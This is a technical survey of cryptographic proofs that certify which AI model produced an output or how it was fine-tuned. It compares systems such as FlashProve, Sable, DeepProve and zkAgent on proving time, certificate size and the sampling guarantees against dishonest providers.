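Claude helped design FlashProve, and AI wrote the code that runs on the GPU and the processor. Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team stated the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). The Lean proofs cover the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge.

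FlashProve has two verifiers. One is written in Lean and runs slowly, and Lean proofs show that it accepts only claims the soundness theorem covers. The other is written in C++ for everyday use. The two agreed on every test certificate, but the team has not proved that they always will.

Pogorelec adds that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are three separate versions of the system, and Anthropic doesn't promise that they match. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they express the intended guarantees, because a computer can check that a theorem follows from its definitions but not that the definitions describe the right thing.

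There are no formal proofs about the prover's code. A bug there can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, so it poses little risk to customers. The risk is greater for the provider, because a faulty prover could leak the model's weights or fail to certify an honest reply.

The team has also formally proved zero knowledge, meaning that the weights stay secret, only for requests that the prover handles one at a time. The rate of 110 tokens per second comes from batches of 24, which the proof doesn't yet cover. With the proved guarantee, the rate today is 17.6 tokens per second, which raises the overhead from 72 to about 450. Anthropic describes the release as "intermediate progress".

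### VerInf on the same model

VerInf, an open-source system, certified Llama 4 Maverick. Producing the certificate for 1,000 tokens took about 14.3 hours on a DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer from Nvidia. The certificate was 93.6 GB, and checking it took about 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores.

FlashProve proves a single request of similar length about 890 times faster. Some of the speedup comes from the hardware, since an H100 has more than ten times the memory bandwidth of a DGX Spark. Certificate size is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on the machine. FlashProve's certificate is about 5,000 times smaller, although the two systems don't certify exactly the same task.

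VerInf's certificate for Maverick is about 40% of the size of the model's 4-bit weights and takes longer to check than to make. FlashProve shows that VerInf's design, rather than Maverick's size, makes the certificate so large and slow to check.

### Which growth rates the data confirm

NanoZK is the best test of the theory because it measures one system on one machine at several sizes. The table shows its results for attention and the proof size for a layer. A circuit has one row for each step it covers, with the total rounded up to a power of two.

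| Width | Circuit rows | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2¹⁴ | 0.9 s | 0.013 s | 5.2 KB |
| 32 | 2¹⁷ | 5.1 s | 0.095 s | 5.3 KB |
| 64 | 2¹⁹ | 22.0 s | 0.365 s | 5.5 KB |
| 128 | 2²¹ | 92.9 s | 1.747 s | 5.7 KB |
| 256 | 2²² | 184.3 s | 3.396 s | 5.8 KB |

From the first line to the last, the number of rows grows by a factor of 256. Proving time grows by a factor of about 205 and checking time by about 261, while the proof grows by only 0.6 KB. This fits the kind of commitment that NanoZK shares with Bulletproofs, for which, in theory, both times grow like *n* and proof size grows like log *n*. The number of weights in an attention layer grows with the square of the width, also by a factor of 256 here, so both times grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

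Checking time that grows this fast would be a serious problem for a large model. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a survey of the field, gives 24 milliseconds for checking a NanoZK layer. That is close to the 22 milliseconds that *NanoZK* reports for the feed-forward part, whose circuit has the same 2¹⁷ rows at every width tested. Attention needs 2²⁴ rows at GPT-2's width of 768. If the trend in the table continues, checking would take about 14 seconds per layer, or nearly three minutes for the whole model.

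The DeepProve figures are also consistent with proving time growing in proportion to model size, though there are only two of them. Proving takes twice as long per token for Gemma 3 as for GPT-2. If this is the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3 that Xia and colleagues tested, it has 2.2 times as many parameters as GPT-2.

Comparisons between systems show much less about the effect of model size. Dividing the operations in the certified pass, 2*NT*, by the proving time puts the systems on a common scale. VerInf certifies about 7 × 10⁸ operations per second, as does DeepProve on GPT-2. zkLLM reaches 7 × 10¹⁰, Sable 2.8 × 10¹² and FlashProve 3.7 × 10¹² in batches of 24. The last three figures rise because the systems for the largest models are mostly the newest and run on the fastest GPUs, not because proving takes less time per operation as models grow.

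Comparing Sable with FlashProve supports the claim that proving time scales with active parameters. Their proving rates are within a factor of 1.4 of each other when counting only Maverick's 17 billion active parameters. Counting all 400 billion would make FlashProve about 30 times faster than Sable, which is hard to believe because both run on a single modern GPU and FlashProve also has to hide the weights.

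These figures can't confirm the growth rates for hash-based certificates. The table has only one measurement each for Sable and FlashProve, so it can't show whether their certificates grow like √*n* or log² *n*. Confirming the rates would require measuring one hash-based system at several model sizes, with the same security level and text length each time.

### Why a smaller model can have a larger certificate

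Sable's certificate for a model with 32 billion parameters is 7.5 times as large as FlashProve's for one with 400 billion. Sable's text is four times as long, which would double the certificate if its size grew with the square root of the witness. The difference in security levels should make Sable's certificate smaller, because the number of spot checks is proportional to the bits of security, and FlashProve's target of 128 bits requires about a quarter more checks than Sable's 103. After accounting for both differences, a factor of more than four remains, which must come mostly from how each system encodes and opens its data.

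The type of commitment affects certificate size even more. zkLLM commits with elliptic curves, and its certificate for 13 billion parameters is about 100 times smaller than FlashProve's. A single curve point can represent a long list of numbers, while FlashProve's hash-based certificate has to reveal entries of the encoded data.

Certificate size also depends on the number of separate proofs. NanoZK needs about 6.9 KB per layer at GPT-2's width, or 83 KB for twelve layers, so a model with 80 layers of that width would need about 550 KB. The logarithmic growth applies within each layer, but the total size is proportional to the number of layers unless the provider merges the proofs. Recursion, as in ZK-DeepSeek, removes this dependence but requires more proving. A provider can therefore largely choose the size of its certificates, whatever the size of the model.

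### What the verifier saves

The pass that FlashProve certifies takes about 3.5 × 10¹³ operations, which is not much for a modern GPU. Dividing the proving time by the overhead of 72 gives about 0.13 seconds of GPU time per request in vLLM. Checking the certificate takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so most of the check must consist of steps that have to run one after another.

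Someone with the weights and enough GPUs could rerun the request more than 100 times before the check finished. Even an ordinary processor running at 10¹² operations per second could rerun it in about 35 seconds, if its machine could hold the 232 GB of weights.

FlashProve therefore doesn't shorten the customer's wait. Its advantage is that the customer needs neither a GPU nor the weights, and instead downloads 6.24 MB plus another 18.78 MB per request.

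A larger model would narrow the gap between checking time and rerun time, because rerun time grows in proportion to the active parameters, while checking time should grow much more slowly. If checking 1,024 tokens still took 17 seconds, the model would need about 2.2 trillion active parameters for a rerun to take as much GPU time as the check.

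## How do the costs grow with the length of the output, the conversation or the training run?

A circuit that followed token-by-token generation would pass through every layer of the model once per token. For an 80-layer model and a 1,000-token reply, the circuit would have 80,000 model layers in sequence. In a GKR-type proof, both certificate size and checking time grow with the number of layers.

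Once the text is finished, the layers no longer have to run in this order. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the prediction after token 500 depends only on the first 500 tokens. One prefill computes the predictions at all positions together, and the proof only has to show that each prediction matches the token that follows. The circuit is then 80 layers deep for a reply of any length. A longer text makes the circuit wider, which adds only a few sum-check rounds per layer.

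The same property makes checking a text faster than writing it. Solberg's serving engine for Qwen2.5-32B processes a known text of 4,096 tokens in 1.3 seconds but takes 37.4 milliseconds to generate each new token, or about 153 seconds for 4,096 tokens. Sable's proof for a text of this length takes 92.5 seconds, and this time hardly depends on how many of the tokens the model generated. For one long reply on an otherwise idle GPU, proving would therefore take less time than generating. Commercial providers generate replies for many customers at once, which greatly reduces the GPU time per token, so their overhead from proving would be much higher relative to generation.

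### One proof per token or one per text

If a provider makes a new proof for every token it generates and starts each proof from the beginning of the text, the proof for token *t* covers *t* tokens. For a reply of *T* tokens, the prover must then process about *T*²/2 tokens instead of *T*. By the earlier operation count, the work rises from 2*NT* + 2*LdT*² to about *NT*² + ⅔*LdT*³, which grows with the square of the length for short texts and with the cube for very long ones.

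*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves a whole 512-token text from GPT-2 in one pass, taking 0.40 seconds per token. zkGPT, which makes a separate proof for each token, takes 767 times as long. Xia and colleagues report about 0.30 seconds per token for a later version of zkAgent. Checking time fell from 4,361 seconds to 0.42, because the verifier checks one certificate instead of one for each token. Based on the operation count, proving 512 tokens in one pass should be about 256 times faster, so other improvements must account for the remaining factor of roughly three.

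Proving everything in one pass limits how the model can round its numbers. If the rounding scale depended on the whole text, later tokens would change the rounding of earlier ones, and the pass would no longer reproduce the generation. Wang and colleagues set the scales from the weights alone. Their scheme also guarantees that an honest prover can always produce a proof, whereas Sable's prover must abort when a value falls outside a table's range.

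zkAgent is designed for agents, which are models that call outside tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter between stretches of text. The certificate covers the model's tokens and proves where each tool result came from. For a web service, it shows that the data arrived over an encrypted connection from a particular server. For a program that the provider runs, it includes a proof of that program's execution. Proving one run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds and checking it took 0.28 seconds. Proving the 512-token GPT-2 text took about 205 seconds in the same version, so the coding run probably involved a small model or a short text.

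For very short texts, the number of tokens has little effect on proving time. *Seal, Then Sample* reports proving times of 94.8 seconds for 8 tokens and 99.0 seconds for 16 on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Each additional token therefore adds about half a second to roughly 91 seconds of fixed work, mostly on the weights. To spread this fixed work across several requests, the system packs them into one text and blocks attention between them. Proving twelve packed requests took 181.9 seconds, compared with 6.5 times as long for twelve separate proofs.

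### Measured growth

Gailly and colleagues' DeepProve system also certifies the finished text in one pass. Xia and colleagues ran it on a GPU with the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3.

| Prompt + reply (tokens) | Proving time | Certificate | Checking time | Ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 + 0 | 270 s | 12.7 MB | 2.8 s | 60 GB |
| 64 + 32 | 352 s | 14.0 MB | 3.1 s | 72 GB |
| 64 + 128 | 519 s | 15.3 MB | 3.3 s | 96 GB |
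| 256 + 0 | 509 s | 15.3 MB | 3.3 s | 95 GB |
| 64 + 512 | 1,319 s | 18.1 MB | 3.9 s | 254 GB |
| 256 + 512 | 1,465 s | 18.1 MB | 4.5 s | 254 GB |
| 1,024 + 0 | 1,278 s | 18.1 MB | 5.1 s | 260 GB |

When the text grows 16-fold, from 64 to 1,024 tokens, proving takes 4.7 times as long and the certificate grows by 43%. Each fourfold increase in length adds 2.6 to 2.8 MB to the certificate, so its size grows roughly logarithmically. Texts of 576, 768 and 1,024 tokens need nearly the same time and memory, as do texts of 192 and 256 tokens. The prover probably pads every text to the next power of two, so a few extra tokens can push a text into the next size.

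Sable's measurements cover longer texts and a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Text | Committed values | Proving time | Certificate | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 4,096 tokens | 117 billion | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s |
| Four of 4,096 tokens | 355 billion | 253 s | 251 MB | 27 s |
| One of 16,384 tokens | 638 billion | 398 s | 362 MB | 40 s |

The certificate grows roughly with the square root of the number of committed values. Sable stores these values in columns, and each spot check opens every column, so the certificate's size depends mainly on the number of columns.

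The last two rows cover the same number of tokens, but the single long text takes 1.57 times as long to prove. It has four times as many pairs of tokens for attention to compare. The three proving times fit a formula with 39 seconds of fixed work, 10 milliseconds per token and 1.4 microseconds per pair of tokens. The fit alone is not evidence for the formula, since a formula with three unknowns always fits three measurements. However, the formula attributes 48% of the work for 16,384 tokens to attention, which is close to Solberg's separate estimate of about half.

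### Attention at 100,000 tokens and beyond

Each layer runs attention several times in parallel, and each run, called a head, computes a score for every pair of tokens. Ordinary inference software discards the scores as soon as it has used them, but a prover has to account for each one. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers with 40 heads each, so it computes 2,560 scores per pair. Sable's measurements imply about 2,800 committed values per pair, slightly more than one per score.

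The next table extends both trends to longer texts. Only the row for 16,384 tokens contains measured values, and the witness column leaves out the weights.

| Tokens | Values in the witness | Attention's share of the witness | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 billion | 9% | 50 s |
| 16,384 | 600 billion | 63% | 398 s |
| 100,000 | 15 trillion | 91% | 2.3 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 1,400 trillion | 99% | 8.4 days |

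The witness for a million tokens would take up 5.7 petabytes at four bytes per value, while the text takes up about 4 megabytes. The proof would cost about $500 at $2.50 per GPU-hour, the price Solberg uses.

As texts get longer, attention becomes a major part of the work much sooner for a prover than for the model itself. In Qwen2.5-32B, attention takes as many operations as the work on the weights at nearly 100,000 tokens. In Sable, attention takes as much proving time as all other per-token work at about 14,000 tokens. Sum-checks handle the multiplications in attention with few committed values, but softmax needs at least one lookup for each attention score.

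A prover could avoid some of this growth. *FlashProve-Next*, which proves only a sample of the computation, commits once per request to the keys and values of all tokens and uses a sum-check to select the ones it needs. It reports that this cuts the growth of the attention circuit with text length by a factor of more than 100. Changing the model would also help. If each token in a layer attends to a fixed number of earlier tokens, the number of attention scores grows only in proportion to the length.

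### How much text provers accept

FlashProve certifies Llama 4 Maverick but accepts 1,024 tokens per request, about a thousandth of the million-token window that Meta gives for the model. Attestable's prover handles up to about 16,000 tokens, and noze points out that this is one sixteenth of the 256,000 that Gemma 4 31B accepts.

Attestable also proves long texts more slowly, at 53 tokens per second for a single text of 16,000 tokens compared with 77 for four texts of about 4,000 each. The long text takes about 1.45 times as long as the four short ones together, similar to Sable's 1.57. Attestable's certificates take less than a second to check and are 4.6 to 8.3 MB, so certificates for texts of this length can be far smaller than Sable's.

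Sable ran out of GPU memory when Solberg tried a text of 32,000 tokens. Its prover works through the model one layer at a time, so the witness for one layer has to fit on the GPU. By the trends above, that witness needs about 38 gigabytes for 16,384 tokens and about 122 gigabytes for 32,768, and the GPU has 96. A longer context window would require the prover to divide each layer into smaller pieces, for example by attention head.

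### Splitting a text and linking the parts

A provider can also divide the text itself. Later tokens depend on earlier ones only through the keys and values each layer computed for them. The prover commits to the keys and values of the first part, proves that part, and uses the same commitment as an input to the proof of the second part. The verifier checks that both certificates contain the same commitment. *Seal, Then Sample* links the layers of a model in the same way, with one commitment shared between each piece and the next.

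For Qwen2.5-32B, the keys and values are about 131,000 numbers per token, or about 1% of the values that Sable commits to per token, even excluding attention scores. Linking the parts therefore adds little work. Splitting only limits how much memory the prover needs at once. It doesn't reduce the work on attention, because tokens in the last part still have to be compared with all earlier ones.

However, certificates get larger as the text gets longer. A text of 16,384 tokens has 134 million pairs of tokens. If each part could cover that many pairs, a text of 100,000 tokens would need about 37 parts and a text of a million tokens about 3,700. At 362 MB per part, the certificates would total roughly 13.5 GB and 1.35 TB. Their total size would then grow with the square of the length of the text, as the attention work does.

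Recursion can merge these certificates into one. Solberg estimates that proving the hashing in Sable's verifier would add about 5.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 6% of the main proof's time, and 12 seconds for 16,384 tokens, or 3%. The share falls because the verifier's work grows more slowly than the prover's. These figures leave out the verifier's field arithmetic, which Solberg hasn't built yet.

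A conversation is already divided into turns, because the customer wants an answer after every message. *FlashProve-Next* makes one proof per turn and links the turns with a chain of hashes. Each hash covers the model's identifier, the session, the turn number, the request, the reply, any hidden reasoning that the model will see again, and the previous hash. The customer checks the certificates in order and keeps the latest hash to detect whether the provider later rewrites the history. No proof has to verify another, so the total certificate size grows with the number of turns.

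Proving time can grow faster than that. In a conversation with 50 turns of 1,000 tokens each, the prover processes 1.275 million tokens instead of 50,000 if every proof starts from the beginning. Reusing the commitments to earlier keys and values avoids most of the repetition. The provider can also issue a single certificate at the end, but then the customer has to act on earlier answers before they have been checked. A single pass can cover the whole conversation only if every reply came from the same growing text. If the provider summarised old messages or removed earlier reasoning, later replies came from a different text and need a separate pass.

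### Proofs of fine-tuning

Training consists of many steps. In each one, the trainer runs the model on a batch of text, works backwards to compute how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. A step takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model alone.

As with a finished text, different machines can prove different steps of a completed training run at the same time if the trainer commits to the weights after every step. This is possible because each proof needs only the weights before and after its own step. The total work is still proportional to the number of steps.

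The proofs closest to practical use cover low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices beside each large one. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of VeriLoRA, which proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. According to Xia and colleagues, one step takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. At 249 seconds per step, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take one GPU 29 days. Checking is also slow when every step has its own certificate. Xia and colleagues measured 47 seconds per step for the largest model and 2,048 tokens, which comes to more than five days for 10,000 steps.

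Merging the certificates solves the checking problem. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) link the training steps in a chain by giving each step's proof fingerprints of the weights before and after the step. They then merge the proofs recursively in pairs, first into one certificate per pass through the training data and then into one for the whole run. For 10,000 steps, this takes 14 rounds of merging. The final certificate is 4 to 6 MB, and checking it takes less than 200 milliseconds. It also shows that every batch came from a dataset the trainer committed to in advance, and that the trainer kept to declared limits on the amount of each kind of data.

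Proving one step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, so proving 10,000 steps one at a time would take two to four days. This is hard to compare with VeriLoRA because Xia and colleagues found no stated model size. Akgül and colleagues' cost formula is also puzzling because it counts the trainable parameters and attention but omits the unchanged weights, which each step also uses. If the proof doesn't cover those weights, it can't fully guarantee that the updates were correct.

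### Auditing the finished model

In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer proves the finished model's score on test texts, without revealing the weights, instead of proving the training steps. The auditor first chooses what to measure, such as how well the model predicts text or how its error differs between two groups. The auditor picks the test texts only after the trainer has committed to the finished weights, so the trainer can't tune the model to them.

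The cost depends on the model and the test texts, not on the number of training steps. For 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second. These times come from separate measurements of each model's main operations, so a complete certificate would probably take longer.

Such an audit can't establish how the trainer produced the weights. Two models with the same score may have been trained on different data or with very different amounts of computing power, so a regulator who wants to enforce a limit on training compute needs evidence about the run itself. The audit can show that a model predicts a particular text suspiciously well, which suggests the text was in the training data, but it can't prove that a text was absent.

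### Frontier training runs

Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 H100 GPUs. FlashProve certifies 3.7 × 10¹² operations per second on one H100, so the same GPUs would need about 20 years to prove the whole run. Meta reported about 31 million GPU-hours for the training, so the proof would take roughly 90 times as much GPU time as the training itself. This estimate is too low, because FlashProve certifies the forward pass of an integer model, while training also involves a backward pass and normally uses floating-point numbers.

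*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes proving only the steps that an auditor challenges. It cites an earlier estimate that proving everything would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. In the proposed design, the trainer publishes fingerprints of the data, initial weights and architecture before the run. During each step, the GPUs hash six tables of intermediate values per layer. When the auditor challenges a step, the trainer reruns it and proves that the results match the published hashes.

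A trainer could in principle publish hashes for a run that never took place. The proposal therefore includes devices, controlled by the auditor or secured by the chip maker, that record traffic between machines in the data centre. The trainer has to show that the challenged steps produced the recorded traffic.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the trainer's extra costs at $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of this pays for making the GPUs produce exactly the same result every time, which slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in a test with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Hashing adds an estimated 0.5% to 1.5%. The trainer also has to store recent weights, which take up about 810 GB per step, or 81 TB for 100 steps. These percentages don't include the proofs for the challenged steps.

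The overhead of repeatable results and hashing grows in proportion to the length of the run, so its share of the budget stays about the same. The storage needed doesn't grow with the run if the trainer keeps only the most recent weights. But nobody has built the full system, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months. One of the 13 open problems they list is serious for large models, because when several GPUs share the work of a single layer, the existing settings for exactly repeatable results reduce the bandwidth between them by 64% to 89%. The proposal also covers only the initial training of dense models, leaving out mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, both of which developers increasingly rely on to build frontier models.

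## How much does it save to prove only a random sample?

The proposal for frontier training runs has the trainer prove only the steps that an auditor challenges. A provider can do the same within a single reply:

1. The provider runs the model and commits to every intermediate value, usually with a Merkle tree.
2. A random challenge, which the provider could not predict when it committed, picks a few pieces of the computation. A piece can be a whole layer or one matrix product for one token.
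3. The provider opens the inputs and outputs of those pieces and proves that each output follows from its input and the committed weights.

Neighbouring pieces share committed values, so the output of one is the input of the next. If the provider cheated, at least one piece has an output that doesn't follow from its input, and the provider can't repair that piece after seeing the challenge.

### Why the model's size drops out

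Suppose pieces containing a fraction σ of the work are wrong, and the challenge picks pieces in proportion to the work they contain. One random pick misses the wrong pieces with probability 1 − σ. Each of *k* independent picks misses them with the same probability, so all of them miss with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ, and the chance of catching the provider is

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

If half the work is wrong, ten random samples catch it 99.9% of the time. If a tenth is wrong, 44 samples catch it 99% of the time. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of parameters. A full proof for a model with ten times as many layers takes about ten times as long, but a sampled proof still covers the same number of layers. The provider's work still grows somewhat with model size, because wider layers make each sampled piece larger and the provider has to commit to every intermediate value, although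 committing takes far less work than proving.

This advantage depends on σ staying the same as the model grows. A provider that swaps in a cheaper model gets nearly every piece wrong, so σ stays near 1 whatever the model's size. But a cheat that needs only one wrong piece out of *M* has σ = 1/*M*, and catching it half the time requires proving half the pieces. Full proofs avoid this weakness because their polynomial encoding spreads out every error, but sampled proofs have that protection only inside the pieces they prove.

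### Challenges derived by hashing

If the provider computes the challenge itself by hashing its commitments, it can retry until the sample misses the wrong pieces. Suppose a cheating provider can make 2⁶⁴ attempts. Keeping its total chance of success to at most 2⁻⁴⁰ requires 2⁶⁴ × (1 − σ)ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴⁰, so *k* must be at least 104 when σ = 0.5. *FlashProve-Next* uses 105 because it reserves half of the permitted error for other parts of the proof.

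The last two columns of the table come from that paper, and the first applies the same rule to a single attempt.

| Share of work that is wrong (σ) | One attempt, error 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2³⁰ attempts, error 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁶⁴ attempts, error 2⁻⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 51 | 105 |
| 0.3 | 80 | 100 | 205 |
| 0.2 | 128 | 159 | 327 |
| 0.1 | 270 | 336 | 691 |

For small σ, the last column is roughly 73/σ, so halving the share that the system must detect doubles the number of samples.

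Choosing a small sample by hashing the provider's commitment gives almost no protection, because a cheating provider can change the commitment and retry until the sample misses the wrong pieces. *Seal, Then Sample* tested this on GPT-2, drawing ten of 25 pieces when two of the 25 were wrong. Cheating took three attempts on average, at 12.5 milliseconds each. A system that samples so few pieces needs a random challenge from the auditor or a public source of random numbers, issued after the provider's commitment is on record. The service also has to accept only one commitment per request, since a provider that registers several can choose among them later.

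### Random paths through Llama-2-7B

Anchuri and colleagues check a connected path of neurons, which are individual numbers inside the model. The verifier picks a random number in the output and asks for all the values and weights that produced it. It recomputes the number, then picks one of those values at random and repeats the check one layer further back until it reaches the prompt. They first considered checking isolated neurons, but different models often behave alike in their early layers, so a random check there would usually pass even if the wrong model had been run.

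For Llama-2-7B, the provider commits to 192 tables of intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, and each opening takes another 0.007 milliseconds. The proof is about 3.4 MB, half of it weights, and takes 12.44 milliseconds to check. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it, though the proof is only 183 kB.

The two systems offer very different guarantees. The path test is meant to catch a provider that ran another model. In experiments, it distinguished Llama-2-7B from its chat version, although their weights differ by only about 5%. The average gap between a claimed value and the recomputed one rose from about 0.013 in the first block to 0.267 in the last. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge intermediate values that would pass, and none of about 3.5 million tested paths came close. This is good evidence that those particular attacks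 fail, but it isn't a proof. They leave quantized models to future work, a significant omission because quantization is an obvious way to save money and its errors are easier to mistake for ordinary rounding.

The guarantee is weak against a provider that can cheat in any way. Checking one path catches a single altered value in a layer of width *N* with probability at most 1/*N*, or 1 in 4,096 for a layer as wide as Llama-2-7B's hidden size. Checking more paths raises this chance in proportion but also makes the proof larger.

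*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) audits whole layers, favouring those where errors change the output most. It also selects some layers at random, because a fixed choice would leave the others unguarded. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, proving takes 98.6 milliseconds (0.97% of the model's running time) and checking takes 12 milliseconds (0.12%). The system caught 96% of the attacks in the paper's tests, a rate specific to those attacks. The paper's general bound has the same form as the formula above, multiplied by the chance that the audit selects a layer containing an error.

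### Five pieces of Llama-2-70B

*Seal, Then Sample* divides Llama-2-70B into 163 pieces, two for each of the 80 layers plus three more. The provider always proves the two pieces that touch the prompt and the answer, along with three of the other 161 picked by the challenge. These proofs use sum-checks and lookups, as a full certificate would.

The one recorded run had room for only eight tokens. Committing to all the boundaries between pieces and proving five pieces took 1,259 seconds. The proof was 4.34 MiB and took 46.3 seconds to check without the weights. Running the integer model took about 13.5 hours, much longer than the proof, because that part of the software used a single processor thread. Registering the model, which is done only once, took another 5.4 hours.

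If exactly one of the 161 pieces is wrong, a random sample of three includes it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%. A sample of twenty includes it with probability 12.4%. If 80 pieces are wrong, a sample of three catches the provider 87.5% of the time.

A test on TinyLlama measured the saving by proving the same computation at several sample sizes. The last two columns are calculated from the number of pieces.

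| Random samples out of 45 | Commit and prove | Proof size | Checking time | Catches one wrong piece | Catches 22 wrong pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 159 s | 1.25 MiB | 1.5 s | 4.4% | 74% |
| 5 | 277 s | 1.77 MiB | 1.7 s | 11% | 97% |
| 10 | 325 s | 5.08 MiB | 3.7 s | 22% | 99.96% |
| 45 | 1,256 s | 25.98 MiB | 17.7 s | 100% | 100% |

Sampling five pieces cuts the proving time to 22% of the full amount and still catches nearly any cheat that affects half the model. The saving is smaller than the share of pieces sampled would suggest, partly because the provider must still commit to every boundary and prove the two end pieces, and those steps together took 62.5 seconds.

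A suspicious auditor can later demand proofs of the remaining pieces under the same commitments, if the provider has kept the intermediate values. But packing several requests into one proof weakens the audit. Twelve packed requests share one random draw, so the auditor gets one chance to catch an error instead of twelve.

### Sampling the floating-point run

Both the 70B run and the TinyLlama test certify an integer model. *FlashProve-Next* instead samples the ordinary floating-point run, allows a rounding tolerance for each operation, and commits to the recorded values after the reply ends.

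The system draws samples from three separate pools: work on the prompt, work on the reply, and the choice of each generated token. With a single pool, cheating on a short reply to a long prompt would be easy to miss, because few samples would come from the reply. A 500-token reply to a 10,000-token prompt accounts for about 5% of the work. Drawing 105 samples from each pool makes 315 in total. At σ = 0.1 the total rises to 2,073, which would take about 6.6 times as much proving work.

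Common ways of saving money affect much more than half of the work, so a threshold of one half is less lax than it sounds. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters, rounding the weights to 4 bits caused failures in matrix products that account for 68% of the work. The design also counts an operation as wrong if anything feeding into it, up to three steps back, is wrong, and by that count all of the work was wrong.

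| Model | Samples | Challenge | Total proving time | Proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 315 | hash | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 153 | from outside | 570 s | 8 MiB | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | from outside | 273 s | 8 MiB | 7.2 s |

The first run used an older prover and a slower GPU, so the smaller number of samples explains only part of the difference between the first two rows. The provider pads the 8 MiB proofs to exactly that size so that their length reveals nothing. In a separate test with 12 samples, the verifier accepted the honest proof and rejected all 13 dishonest ones, which included skipped layers, 4-bit weights and a changed system prompt.

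The 153-sample proof still took about 103 times as long as generating the reply. FlashProve's ratio was lower, at 72, even though it proved everything in a model more than 600 times as large. The two ratios have different baselines, but proving is clearly still slow in this system, even with sampling. The prover does a lot of work for such a small model to hide the weights, check tolerances and support 153 separate samples, and a large model would require most of this work too.

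Sampled proofs are expected to grow more slowly than the computations they check. *FlashProve-Next* estimates that opening the secret weights would require about 110 million committed values for a 400-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, compared with 12 million in the 315-sample run on Qwen3-0.6B. Extending the text for Qwen3-0.6B from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens should less than double the whole proof, from about 3.4 billion values to between 5.2 and 6.6 billion. Nobody has yet confirmed these estimates with a full proof for a large model. The six samples for Qwen3-4B are two per pool, so if half the work in a pool were wrong, they would miss it a quarter of the time.

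Recording the run also slows the service. The first version slowed token generation by 53% to 85%. A later version, tested on Qwen3-4B, reduced overall throughput by 1% to 13%, with the largest losses for long texts and many simultaneous requests.

### What a sample can miss

The guarantee in *FlashProve-Next* says nothing about deviations below its threshold. At the default setting, just under half of the work in a pool, or just under half of the generated tokens, could be wrong without contradicting what the certificate promises. The actual chance of detection falls off gradually below that point, as the formula shows for one attempt:

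| Share of the pool that is wrong | Escapes 51 samples | Escapes 105 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.002% |
| 1% | 60% | 35% |
| 0.2% (one token in 500) | 90% | 81% |

A single altered token in a 500-token reply would therefore usually go undetected. This hardly matters if the concern is a provider saving money, because changing one token saves nothing, but it matters a great deal if the token is a digit in a drug dosage or the word "not". When the provider derives the challenge by hashing, even the 105 samples in the 10% row offer little protection, because a cheating provider would need only about 64,000 attempts on average to get past them.

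Some cheats save a lot of computing while making few pieces wrong. *FlashProve-Next* estimates that one such cheat could save about 70% of the work on the prompt while only about 4% of the work counted as wrong, though it would have to be designed specifically to get around the paper's checks. The guarantee doesn't cover this cheat because full protection would multiply the proving work by a factor that grows with the number of layers.

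Small permitted errors can also add up. *Seal, Then Sample* allows a range of results in its normalisation steps and cites a construction by Or Zamir in which small deviations at each layer change a network's final output. Sampling more pieces doesn't help here, because every piece passes its own check.

Two of the prototypes also give up zero knowledge. Anchuri and colleagues' prototype reveals raw weights and intermediate values along each path, and *Seal, Then Sample* adds no masking to its proofs. Both are therefore better suited to open models. Both could instead prove the sampled pieces in zero knowledge, which should still take much less work than proving the whole model that way. *FlashProve-Next* masks all secret values, but the security proof for the masking in its 8 MiB version is unfinished.

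### Proving a random share of requests

A provider can also sample whole requests and prove each selected one in full. The same formula applies, with σ as the share of requests on which the provider cheats. If the provider cheats on 1% of requests, 459 random audits will detect it with 99% probability, whether the service has answered ten thousand requests or a billion. A full proof of a request detects even a single altered token in that request.

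The provider must commit to every reply before it learns which ones the auditor will select. Otherwise, it could run the advertised model only for those. It must also keep enough data to prove any reply later, and the auditor must treat a missing proof as a failure. *FlashProve-Next* suggests auditing at most 1% of replies, which at its current overhead would roughly double the computing a service needs.

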